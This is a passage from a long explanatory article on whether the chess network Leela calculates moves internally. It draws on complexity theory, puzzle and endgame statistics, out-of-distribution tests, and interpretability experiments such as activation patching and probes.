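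Storage runs out much sooner. Between layers, this network holds 64 lists of 1,024 numbers. If it used one number per square for each future board, it would have room for 1,024 boards, fewer than the 1,225 that can arise after two plies. It could save space by recording only the moves that lead to each position, or by packing several facts into one number. Even so, a selective search seems far more realistic than an exhaustive one, since three candidate moves with two replies each and two answers to each reply would make only 12 lines.

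The number of layers also limits how far ahead the network could search. If it needed one layer per ply to work forward, one layer to evaluate the resulting position and one layer per ply to carry the evaluation back, 15 layers would allow seven plies. If it needed two layers per ply in each direction, they would allow only three.

The network processes all 64 squares at once, so it could examine several candidate moves in the same layers if it had enough room to represent them. But each ply starts from the position that the previous one produced, so looking further ahead takes more layers, and the number of layers is fixed.

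### What theory adds

Computer scientists have studied this limit by comparing transformers with circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with a manageable number of these gates can solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in this class. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision.

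Under standard assumptions, many problems lie outside TC⁰, including general forms of planning. Merrill and Sabharwal link this limit to the fact that most of the work within a layer happens in parallel, which also makes transformers efficient to train.

These theorems concern inputs that can grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer may still solve hard problems when the input is small. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so the theorems can't rule out even a network that plays perfect chess in one pass, though it might have to be impossibly large. For chess, it is more useful to know how quickly the required network depth increases with the length of a calculation.

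Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, measured this on a task where a transformer reads a sequence of shuffles of five objects and has to give the combined result. Their trained networks fitted the formula

layers = 4.8 × log₂(number of shuffles) − 15.8

According to this formula, a network with 15 layers can handle about 85 shuffles, and doubling that number takes about five more layers. Widening the network helps far less. Doubling the width of six-layer networks added about seven shuffles.

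A network can handle more steps than it has layers because shuffles combine in pairs. It can merge the first with the second and the third with the fourth at the same time, then merge the two results. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a strict limit on depth, without unproven assumptions, for a similar task in which each step applies a new function to the previous result. But the proof applies to decoders, the usual design for language models, where each token receives information only from earlier ones. Leela is an encoder, where tokens can also receive information from later ones. The paper shows that an encoder needs only about log L layers for L steps of the same task.

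A line in which every reply is forced, like the one in position A, is a single chain and might allow this kind of shortcut. A shortcut is harder to find when both players have choices. White needs only one winning move at each turn, but it must work against all of Black's replies, so deciding whether White wins is like evaluating a circuit with alternating OR and AND gates. Under another standard assumption, a network can't evaluate arbitrary circuits of unlimited size, even if its number of layers grows logarithmically with circuit size. This doesn't rule out a shortcut for a few plies on a chessboard, but it suggests that forced lines are much easier for a network than lines with real choices on both sides.

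A transformer is much less restricted when it can write down intermediate results. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer that can write T intermediate tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. Leela's policy network cannot write intermediate tokens.

### Whether training finds the search

A network may be able to implement a search procedure that training never produces. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), small transformers received a start, a goal and a set of one-way links between points, and had to name the next point on the route. Examples varied in how many steps the network had to look ahead.

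When the researchers generated the links at random, most examples needed only one or two steps. The resulting network did badly on longer routes, even at lengths that had occurred in training. A six-layer network trained on an equal mix of lengths, with useful shortcuts removed, was almost perfect. A network trained on routes of up to 12 steps could also handle routes of 13 and 14 steps, but nothing longer.

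The researchers then traced how the successful networks worked. For each point, the network stored the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could double with each layer. This is a real search procedure in a forward pass, and it examines all the starting points in parallel. On larger graphs, however, networks increasingly failed to learn it, and making them bigger didn't help.

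In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain why the training examples matter so much. They trained networks to determine which points in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle connections up to 3ᴸ steps long, or nine steps for two layers. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs was nearly perfect on new graphs of the same type. But it failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate chains, even though no connection in them was longer than nine steps.

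The network had learned a shortcut, predicting that two points are connected if both have many links. According to Ye and colleagues' analysis, training examples within the network's capacity encourage the correct algorithm, while those beyond it encourage the shortcut. When they removed the examples that exceeded this capacity, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm.

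The type of graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on separate chains. A chessboard is a grid, so a network may learn more easily which squares a piece can reach. However, finding a route for one piece is much simpler than choosing a move against an opponent.

Nobody filters chess training data in this way. In some positions the result depends on a short forced line like the one in A, while in many others it depends on play too far ahead for 15 layers to work out. If the graph results carry over to chess, the first kind of position would encourage a network to learn some look-ahead and the second would encourage heuristics. The balance would depend on how often each kind came up in training.

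## What a network's play can reveal

A network that searches internally should have more trouble with long combinations than short ones, change its evaluation of a position when it finds a forced win, and handle unfamiliar positions better than a network that relies on patterns. Researchers have tested all three predictions, but most of the results have more than one explanation.

### Accuracy and the length of a mate

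A mate in N takes 2N − 1 plies. A network that searched every line to a fixed depth would solve almost all mates within that depth and few beyond it. A selective search's success rate would fall more gradually as mates got longer, because each extra ply is another chance to leave out the right move. For a network that relies on patterns, the length of the mate would matter only indirectly, through how natural the first move looks and how often similar positions came up in training.

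Lin and colleagues and Miłosz and colleagues both tested Leela's BT4 network on Lichess puzzles that end in mate, without search:

| Mate in | Plies | Solved (Lin and colleagues) | Solved (Miłosz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 5 | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 9 | 70.7% | 58.0% |

Miłosz and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the network's first choice kept the forced mate at every turn. Lin and colleagues don't state a scoring rule with their figures, and a more lenient rule might explain their higher result for mates in five. The puzzles also differed, because Miłosz and colleagues removed the longer mates that Lichess includes in its mate-in-five category.

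Part of the decline comes from longer mates having more moves to get right. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after one move by each side. If those positions are about as hard as other mates in four, we can divide each figure from Miłosz and colleagues by the one above it to estimate how often BT4 gets the first move right. This gives 98.9% for mates in two, 93.7% for mates in three, 83.3% for mates in four and 75.2% for mates in five. So the first move itself seems to get harder to find as the mate gets longer.

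A selective search would produce this kind of decline, but so could learned patterns, because a pattern for a longer mate needs more conditions and the network will have seen fewer examples of it. There is no sudden drop, which would have suggested an exhaustive search with a fixed horizon.

BT4 also occasionally misses a mate in one, in about 12 of the 20,000 positions that Miłosz and colleagues used. Lin and colleagues describe a position where it gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. A program that tried every legal move and recognized checkmate would never miss a mate in one.

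Even so, a network that plays the wrong move may still have found the mate. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that a smaller Leela network solved in its middle layers but got wrong in its final output. Of these puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

### The opposite trend in composed problems

The commenter who had argued with Jenner about patterns, p.b., ran a separate test on composed problems rather than positions from games. p.b. (2024) explained in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that composers usually design problems to require reasoning and to be hard to guess. The problems also differ somewhat from the positions Leela trained on, so a network that relied on familiar patterns should find them difficult.

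p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association of problem composers. After removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left. In many of these White is winning easily, and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate, which Leela did not learn to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

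Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems and solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones. People and search programs generally find longer mates harder, so p.b. took this as evidence that Leela wasn't solving the problems by looking ahead. To explain the pattern, p.b. suggested that composers want their solutions to be surprising, and in a short problem most of the surprise has to be in the first move.

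There are several possible reasons why the trend is the reverse of the one on Lichess:

- Short mates from real games often start with a check or a capture, which a network might favor anyway. Composers tend to avoid such obvious first moves.
- p.b. scored only the first move, whereas Miłosz and colleagues required the whole line. This can't be the full explanation, because the estimated accuracy on the first move alone also falls with length.
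- If the 1,274 mates were spread evenly, there would be only about 150 of each length. Each percentage would then have a margin of error of around 8 points.

The first reason seems the most important. If it is right, how natural the first move looks can matter more than how long the line is, which supports the pattern explanation. But neither set of positions varies the length of the line while keeping the first move equally natural, so neither isolates the effect of length.

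### Whether the evaluation agrees with the move

A conventional engine gets its move and its evaluation from the same search. If it finds the mate in position A, it plays Ng6+ and reports that White is winning, even though White is behind in material. If Leela worked the same way, its value head should rate a win as almost certain whenever its policy head has found a mate. If the policy head instead recognized a pattern, that pattern might indicate only that the move often works, which would fit a much lower estimated chance of winning.

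p.b. found that for the mates Leela solved, its average estimate of White's chance of winning was around 40%, whatever the length of the mate. For those it missed, the average was around 30%, even though White was winning in all of them. The estimates also depended heavily on material. When White was far enough behind, the average fell to zero even for problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

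We can use these averages for a rough calculation. Suppose that Leela really saw the mate in some of the problems it solved and gave White a 100% chance in those, and that in the rest it was as unsure as in the problems it missed. To get an average of 40%, it would need to have seen the mate in about one-seventh of the solved problems:

(1/7 × 100%) + (6/7 × 30%) = 40%

The true share could be lower, because the solved problems may have had more promising positions. It could also be much higher if the policy head can benefit from look-ahead that doesn't reach the value head, which is plausible because the two heads learned from different targets.

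Other evidence also suggests that the two heads can disagree. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 further through games against itself, then examined positions from Lichess puzzles where it had previously chosen the wrong move and now chose the right one. Its probability for the right move rose by 36 to 42 percentage points on average. But the median of its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing rose only from 0.02 to between 0.08 and 0.10. This resembles p.b.'s result, although the solution to an ordinary puzzle doesn't always lead to a certain win.

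They also give examples of the reverse, where the value head detects a win but the policy head ranks the winning move lower. In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice forces mate in three. When the researchers ran the original BT4 on the positions after each candidate move, the value head scored the sacrifice at 100% and the alternatives at most 62%, but the policy head had ranked the sacrifice third. The value head evaluated the board after the sacrifice, one ply closer to mate. It may detect some mates only from that closer position, in which case low estimates at the start of p.b.'s problems would not mean that it can't detect mates at all.

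### Lucky first moves

Jenner offered a different explanation in a reply to p.b.'s post. The problems might be so hard that Leela often couldn't solve them, and got the first move right partly by luck because the move looked natural. The look-ahead paper tried to exclude such cases by using only puzzles where a much weaker network gave the right move a probability below 5% and Leela gave it more than 50%.

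Jenner's explanation led to several predictions about p.b.'s problems. The weak network would give the right first moves a reasonable probability, and Leela would be less confident than on the paper's puzzles. Leela would also often start a line correctly but go wrong later. The paper's experiments on Leela's internals would show smaller effects. Jenner offered to test these predictions if p.b. shared the problems.

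p.b. had considered filtering the problems with a weaker network, but expected critics to object that this would select problems that transformers are bad at and then show that a bigger transformer is bad at them too.

Both concerns are reasonable. Without a filter, we can't tell which correct moves reflect an understanding of the tactic, but filtered results apply only to an unusual group of positions. Jenner's filter suits the question of whether Leela ever looks ahead, whereas p.b. wanted to know how much look-ahead contributes to its success.

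They had similar views on that second question. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. p.b. accepted that the results would also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and occasionally looks ahead, but thought the results ruled out a substantial role for deliberate calculation. Jenner thought this went too far, since such difficult problems may not be representative of how Leela plays. That objection seems right. The experiment is good evidence that Leela did not calculate most of these mates, but it can't show how Leela finds the short tactics that it almost always gets right.

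### Play in unfamiliar positions

A search that follows the rules should still work on a board unlike any in the training data, although its evaluation of the positions where it stops might be less reliable. Learned patterns should work on such a board only to the extent that their component parts still apply there.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with a 270-million-parameter network trained to predict Stockfish's best move. They first removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million training positions, so that the network never saw a board with, for example, three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same color. Such positions arise in real games when pawns promote. They then tested the network on these and other unfamiliar boards:

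| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

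The network had clearly learned general rules for moving the pieces. Its success on the unfamiliar puzzles shows that it wasn't matching whole boards from memory. But an additional queen may be irrelevant to a puzzle's tactic, so patterns built from parts that many positions share could also explain that success.

The low figures further down the table are partly due to the test, because many moves in a starting position are about equally good and a network can play well without matching Stockfish. With many knights and rooks on the board, however, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time. If there were 70 legal moves, a random choice would be in the top ten about as often.

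The network made four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, all of them attempts to move a pinned piece. Such errors were rare, since 342 of the puzzle boards had a pinned piece. One was a queen move that would have given checkmate if the queen had not been shielding its own king. A network that recognized the mating pattern but missed the pin would make this mistake.

Whole games allow a more informative comparison. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, which makes memorized openings useless. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between their network and versions of Stockfish weakened to different levels. The network was rated 115 points above the level-2 version in ordinary chess but 124 points below it in Chess960, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves of the Chess960 games for both sides.

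On Lichess, where its opponents were mostly human players and bots of unknown design, the network had almost the same rating in ordinary chess (1550) as in Chess960 (1571). The researchers suggest that Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games, while humans also rely on patterns and memorized openings and so get weaker in Chess960, as the network does. If so, the network depends on familiar positions more like a human player than like a search program. The Lichess comparison is weak, however, because the two games have separate rating scales.

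The network also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It finished last, behind even the weakest version of a search program designed for such variants. This test doesn't isolate look-ahead, because nothing in the network's input indicated that the goal had changed. Even a network with an excellent internal search would play badly if that search were aimed at checkmating a nonexistent king.

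None of this applies directly to the strongest searchless networks, because this network was rated around 1550 on Lichess, roughly average for the site. A network might also look ahead competently in Chess960 but evaluate the resulting positions badly, which would lower its rating too.

### Changing a single piece

Moving the queen between positions A and B changes the right move but leaves the board almost the same. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) ran a large-scale test of this kind in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned an image-editing model on pictures of positions from three million Lichess puzzles, with the next move of the solution marked on the board. Given only a picture, the model generates a version with its chosen move marked.

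The model found the right move in 56% of new puzzles, so it is much weaker than Leela. The researchers then changed one piece in each position and compared the model with a program that copied the move from the most similar training position:

| Result after changing one piece | Image model | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its move when the best move stayed the same | 82.3% | 36.2% |
| Kept its move when the best move changed | 35.3% | 32.1% |
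| Found the new best move | 39.5% | 6.7% |

In one puzzle, the model correctly chose a rook sacrifice that forces mate in three. When the researchers added a white bishop that allowed mate in one, it switched to the quicker mate.

These results rule out simple copying but are less useful for distinguishing look-ahead from general patterns. About a third of the time, the model kept a move that was no longer best. We would expect this if its patterns lacked some exceptions, but a short or unreliable look-ahead would also fail on some of the changed boards.

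### Endgames with known answers

With endgame tablebases, researchers can check every move against perfect play. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) did this for positions with three and four pieces in *On the Road to Perfection?*. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their study is now mainly of historical interest, because it used a 2021 Leela network with an architecture like AlphaZero's, and Leela has since switched to transformers.

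| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes, policy head alone | Mistakes, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against nothing | 20,743 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

The policy head was wrong in fewer than 0.5% of positions in each of these endgames, and a search of 400 simulations removed about 98% or more of its mistakes.

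The distribution of the mistakes is more revealing. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by decision depth, which is the number of plies to mate with best play if the position is winning, or the longest time to mate after a losing move if it is drawn. In the queen-against-rook endgame, the program with search made mistakes only at the greater depths. It could solve the shallow positions regardless of how accurate the policy head was there.

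The policy head alone also made mistakes in shallow positions, and its error rate was higher at depths with fewer positions. We would expect this pattern if the network depended on how many similar examples it had seen, and it differs from the effect of explicit search. But the researchers had not counted how often each depth came up in the training games, so the evidence linking errors to familiarity is indirect. The network could also have a short internal look-ahead that is unreliable.

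Avoiding mistakes in these endgames doesn't require planning, because a player can preserve a win without making progress. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) illustrates the difference with networks whose weights were written directly, without any look-ahead. The network for a queen against a lone king exactly detects mates and stalemates one ply away, but it won only 9.13% of full games. A similar network for a rook against a lone king won 0.57%. Leela's perfect score for the queen endgame shows only that it never threw away the win on a single move.

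### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Much of the evidence about look-ahead comes from puzzles, so it matters what a puzzle score measures. As a comparison for their self-play training, Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of BT4 for 2,000 steps on the solutions to Lichess puzzles, then tested it on different puzzles and in games without search:

| | Original BT4 | After puzzle training |
|---|---|---|
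| All puzzles solved | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| Puzzles rated 2400 or higher solved | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Change in Elo rating | – | −258 |

In 1,000 games against the original, the puzzle-trained network won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. Another version, whose training strongly favored spreading its probabilities over many moves, still solved 83.1% of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original.

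The researchers attribute the puzzle-trained network's collapse to the positions it learned from. A network that trains only on puzzles gets no practice with most of the positions that arise in its own games. Training on puzzles might also teach it to expect a tactic where there isn't one, because every puzzle has a strong move to find. Position A could be a puzzle with Ng6+ as its solution, but position B could not, so a network that always played the sacrifice would get credit for A and never lose any for B.

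A high puzzle score is therefore poor evidence of search. Search has to reject tempting moves that fail as well as find surprising ones that work, and ordinary puzzle sets test rejection much less directly. An extra ply of search made Fritz stronger at every depth Heinz tested, whereas the puzzle-trained network improved at tactics but became much weaker overall. The network could conceivably have learned to look further ahead while getting worse at judging quiet positions, but we can't tell from its puzzle score.

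The self-play experiments show that a small change can raise the score. Across 100,000 puzzles, the original BT4 chose the wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 positions. In 71% of these, the right move was its second choice. The two best self-play training methods mostly corrected such near misses. Neither corrected any of the 390 positions where BT4 had given the right move a probability below 5%.

If training had improved BT4's ability to calculate, we might expect it to find some of the moves to which it had previously given very low probabilities, as a search program does when it finds an unexpected mate. But this kind of training reinforces only moves that the network plays during training, and it rarely plays such moves. The result therefore shows that puzzle scores can rise without any new ability to calculate, but not that the network lacked such an ability before training.

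### Why play alone cannot settle the question

An opponent could not tell a minimax circuit from a complete table of best moves. Real networks make mistakes, which leaves even more room for competing explanations. The same mistake could mean that the network lacked an exception to one of its patterns or that its search left out a line.

People usually take longer over a move when they have more to calculate, so their thinking time is another clue to how they chose it. A searching program can record how many positions it examined. A searchless network does the same amount of computation for every board, so its response time doesn't indicate how it chose the move.

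Tests of play are more useful when each side commits to specific predictions beforehand, as Jenner did for p.b.'s problems. Such tests can then rule out some versions of each account, such as an exhaustive search of every line or a table of memorized boards. But the versions that remain plausible, a selective and unreliable look-ahead and a large set of flexible patterns, make similar predictions for most positions. p.b. concluded that to prove clearly that a network doesn't calculate, researchers would need control over its training data or much better methods for examining its internals.

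## Evidence from inside Leela's network

Researchers can test what a network relies on by changing part of its internal state partway through a forward pass and letting the remaining layers run as usual. In position A, they could alter what the network has stored about h4, the square from which the rook will give mate, and see whether it still plays Ng6+. Jenner and colleagues ran many such experiments on Leela.

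### The network and the puzzles

The team used a Leela network with 109 million parameters. It normally takes the last eight board positions as input, so editing a board would have meant inventing a plausible history for it. To edit boards freely, the team trained the network a little further, until it played equally well from the current board alone.

They also needed positions where look-ahead was likely to matter. Ordinary tactics puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, probably because many of them were easy to solve by pattern matching, according to Jenner's post. The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions were at least three plies long and used a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove the easy ones. A puzzle stayed in the set only if:

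- the tiny network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less
- the full network gave each of them at least 50%
- the tiny network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply was obvious and left only one follow-up to look for

Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, which reuses these puzzles, gives stricter thresholds of 5% and 70% for the tiny network. Either way, about 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The team chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to improve the later results.

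The filter favored sacrifices. The opponent immediately captures the piece that made the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In Position A, for example, the pawn takes the knight on g6.

### Swapping information between two boards

The main experiment used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
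2. Run it on a slightly altered board, where that move is bad, and save the internal state.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the list of numbers for one square with the saved list from the altered board.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and measure how far the probability of the right move has fallen.

Positions A and B could form such a pair. The square h4 is empty on both boards, so its list starts out the same in both runs. If replacing that list in a later layer makes the network less likely to play Ng6+, the network must have brought information to h4 from elsewhere on the board and used it to choose a move.

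A program looked for altered boards in which the best move changed for a reason that simple heuristics would miss. It generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the original move to less than 10% but hardly affected the tiny network's. It rejected boards that were much better for the solver, because a different move might have become very strong. From the rest, it chose the board that changed the tiny network's output the least.

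The team measured the effects in log-odds. For a move with probability p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Reducing the log-odds by 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.15. A move with a probability of 50% has odds of 1, so its odds fall to 0.15 and its probability to 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%. A move that starts at 90% has odds of 9 and falls to 58%.

These are the average effects of patching one square in layer 10:

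| Square patched | Reduction in log-odds | A move at 50% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Where the third ply lands (h4 in position A) | 1.88 | 13% |
| The most influential other square | 0.55 | 37% |

The second row leaves out the altered square and the square where the first ply lands, because both are bound to matter at some point. It gives the largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle, averaged across puzzles. The effect of the third ply's square was more than three times as large, even against this demanding comparison.

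The importance of each square also varied by layer. In the early layers the altered square matters most, because the two runs don't yet differ anywhere else. The third ply's landing square stands out in the middle layers. In the last layers the first ply's landing square matters most, because the policy head uses it to score the move. In the paper's illustration, which has the same combination as position A, the largest effect moves from the altered square h6 to h4 and then to g6. The results were similar when the team measured the value head's estimated chance of winning instead.

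The effects on individual puzzles vary a lot around the averages. Jenner told Filan that they are often large but practically absent in some puzzles, even after filtering. The team examined some of these puzzles and could usually see why, though Jenner accepted that this might not convince anyone else.

### Attention head L12H12

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn to find out how information stored on h4 reaches the squares that determine the score for Ng6+. One head, which they call L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

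In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third ply's landing square to the first ply's. In position A, that would be the weight from h4 to g6.

The team then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The order of the layers also fits, because the third ply's square is important in layers 10 and 11 and the first ply's square dominates after layer 12.

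This is good evidence that information about a later move influences the present decision, which is one of the criteria for internal search. But in most puzzles the loss was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route. The result also depends on the type of puzzle. When the first two plies landed on different squares, removing the single weight did less damage than removing the other 4,095, and patching the whole head had a much smaller effect. L12H12 may have a different function in those positions.

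### Piece-movement heads

The researchers also looked for signs that Leela computes what a piece could do after it has moved. They inspected attention weights and found 22 heads in which squares exchange information mainly along knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. Very few heads seemed specific to the queen, whose moves Leela may handle by combining rook and bishop heads.

They tested these heads on puzzles longer than three plies, which leave something to work out after the third. In the heads that match the piece making the third ply, they blocked information from that piece's landing square to every square except the one it came from. In the paper's example, the Ng6+ puzzle, the rook moves from d4 to h4. Blocking information from h4 to every square except d4 in the rook heads would leave the rook's move intact but hide what it attacks from h4.

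The log-odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking a random square.

This experiment comes closer than the others to showing that Leela works out the consequences of moves. The rook isn't on h4 in the current position, so a network that used only current attacks would have little use for the squares a rook could reach from there. But a network that recognized multi-move patterns would also need some of this information, because the mate works only if the h-file is clear between h4 and the king. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the simplest heuristics than against multi-move patterns.

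### Predicting the third ply with a probe

L12H12 also suggested a design for a probe. It takes the square t where the first ply lands, which we can find from Leela's own output, and scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third ply. Apart from a learned constant, the score is

score of y = (U × h_y) · (V × h_t)

Here h_y and h_t are the network's lists of numbers for the two squares. The probe learns the matrices U and V, which reduce each list from 768 numbers to 32. The dot means multiplying the two shorter lists number by number and adding up the products. An attention head computes its weights in much the same way.

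The team trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Using the network's state after layer 12, the probe predicted the right square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe scored 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves confidently and that have one clear line. In an ordinary position, there may be no single third ply to predict. The comparison with a random network shows that Leela's training produced the information, but not that Leela calculated the line.

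Jenner told Filan that the probe would be suggestive but hard to interpret without the other experiments. Removing the information the probe identified often damaged Leela's play, but so did arbitrary changes to its internal state. The team did not show that they could use the probe to make Leela choose a particular different move, which would have been much stronger evidence that the probe had found something Leela uses.

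### Longer lines and other types of puzzle

Cruz extended these experiments to the solver's next two moves, the fifth and seventh plies. Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares where the plies land, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. Position A is type 112, because the first two plies land on g6 and the third on h4. If all three plies landed on different squares, the type would be 123.

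For most types of five-ply puzzle, patching the fifth ply's landing square had a noticeable effect. Its size depended on how the last three plies related to each other:

| Last three plies | Effect of patching the final square |
|---|---|
| Solver moves, opponent captures that piece, solver moves elsewhere | strong |
| All three land on different squares | moderate |
| Opponent moves to a new square, solver captures there | weak |

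The order was the same for the third ply and roughly the same for the seventh. Effects for the seventh ply were small, and a probe on Leela predicted its square only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven plies is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

In some types of puzzle, L12H12 also carried information directly from the fifth ply's square to the first ply's. The network therefore may not need a layer for every ply to bring the result of a line back to the first move, although one of the earlier estimates of search depth assumed that it does. Because L12H12 responded to similar sequences at different points in a line, Cruz suggests that it is part of a general mechanism rather than a rule for one particular ply. Some puzzle types were exceptions, such as 12334, where the head mostly carried information from the third ply although the theory predicted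 the fifth.

Leela doesn't seem to use the same mechanism for every tactic. Head L12H12 matters more in lines that end in mate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more in other lines. No single head mattered much in three-ply puzzles of types 122 and 123. If Leela looks ahead in those puzzles, it probably uses several heads or some other mechanism.

### Puzzles with two plausible lines

Looking ahead along a single line isn't search, so Cruz also looked for puzzles where Leela was undecided between two lines. Leela had to assign each first move a probability of at least 30%. After either move, it had to assign at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one follow-up. The solver's four moves across the two lines had to land on different squares, and the correct line could not end in mate. Only 609 of more than four million Lichess puzzles met these and some further conditions.

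Patching the destination square of the third ply in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers both lines.

Part of this effect is automatic, because move probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose two first moves each have a probability of 45%, and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers the score of one of the two by 1, this divides its weight by e and reduces it from 45 to about 17. The weights now add up to about 72, so the other move's probability rises to 45 / 72, or about 63%, although its own score hasn't changed. To find out whether one line affects the rating of the other, researchers would need to look at the scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

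Still, the experiment supports a more modest conclusion. If the later squares of both lines affect the output in the same position, Leela probably represents information about both lines in one forward pass. The evidence is thin, however, because the published plots cover groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles, and in half to two-thirds of the puzzles Leela didn't rate the two first moves about equally.

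L12H12 appeared to handle the two lines independently, carrying information back within each line but not between them. Cruz did see some connection between lines in a few handmade positions with two different mates in two. Leela didn't always find either mate in these positions, so the connection is hard to interpret.

### Breaking the computation into features

Lin and colleagues studied the larger BT4 network with a method that doesn't require choosing in advance which future move to look for. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each may take part in many unrelated computations, so the team trained a simpler substitute for each attention layer and each sub-network that updates the squares. Each substitute had 16,384 features but could use only 30 on any one square.

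The features were easier to understand than neurons. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing. The average was 4.15 for features of the sub-networks, 3.73 for features of the attention layers and 2.05 for neurons. The substitutes were approximate, with errors of up to almost 30% of the size of the original output, so the analysis leaves out anything they failed to reproduce.

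To trace how BT4 arrives at a move, Lin and colleagues removed each active feature in turn and recorded the change in the move's probability. They kept the most influential features, then linked two of them if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than 10%. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

One of their examples is the Ng6+ puzzle from the look-ahead paper. Its pathway includes a group of features for a rook attack from h4 and information that the h7 pawn protects g6. An attention feature in the last layer carries information about this attack back to g6. This agrees well with the patching results despite the different network and method, but it is only one position.

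Another example is the mate in one, mentioned earlier, that BT4 misses. White can mate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, which a bishop on d3 supports, but BT4 prefers to capture on g7 with a pawn. The researchers tried several changes to see what the probability of the mating move depends on:

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from carrying information about the bishop from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
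| Make h7 appear to be defended by a black rook | 9.3% |
| Take White's g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |
| Leave the pawn there but remove the feature that detects it | 90.6% |

The changes involving the bishop and the rook make sense, because the mate depends on White's support for h7 and Black's inability to defend it. But the g2 pawn doesn't affect whether the capture is mate. Lin and colleagues suggest that BT4 overvalues defense here. The pawn protects White's queen on h3 and makes White's position seem secure, which appears to make BT4 less likely to attack.

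BT4 seems to weigh features of the current board against one another incorrectly here, whereas a search would have found the mate. Such misses are rare, so we shouldn't generalize too much from this one.

### Do separate pathways amount to a comparison?

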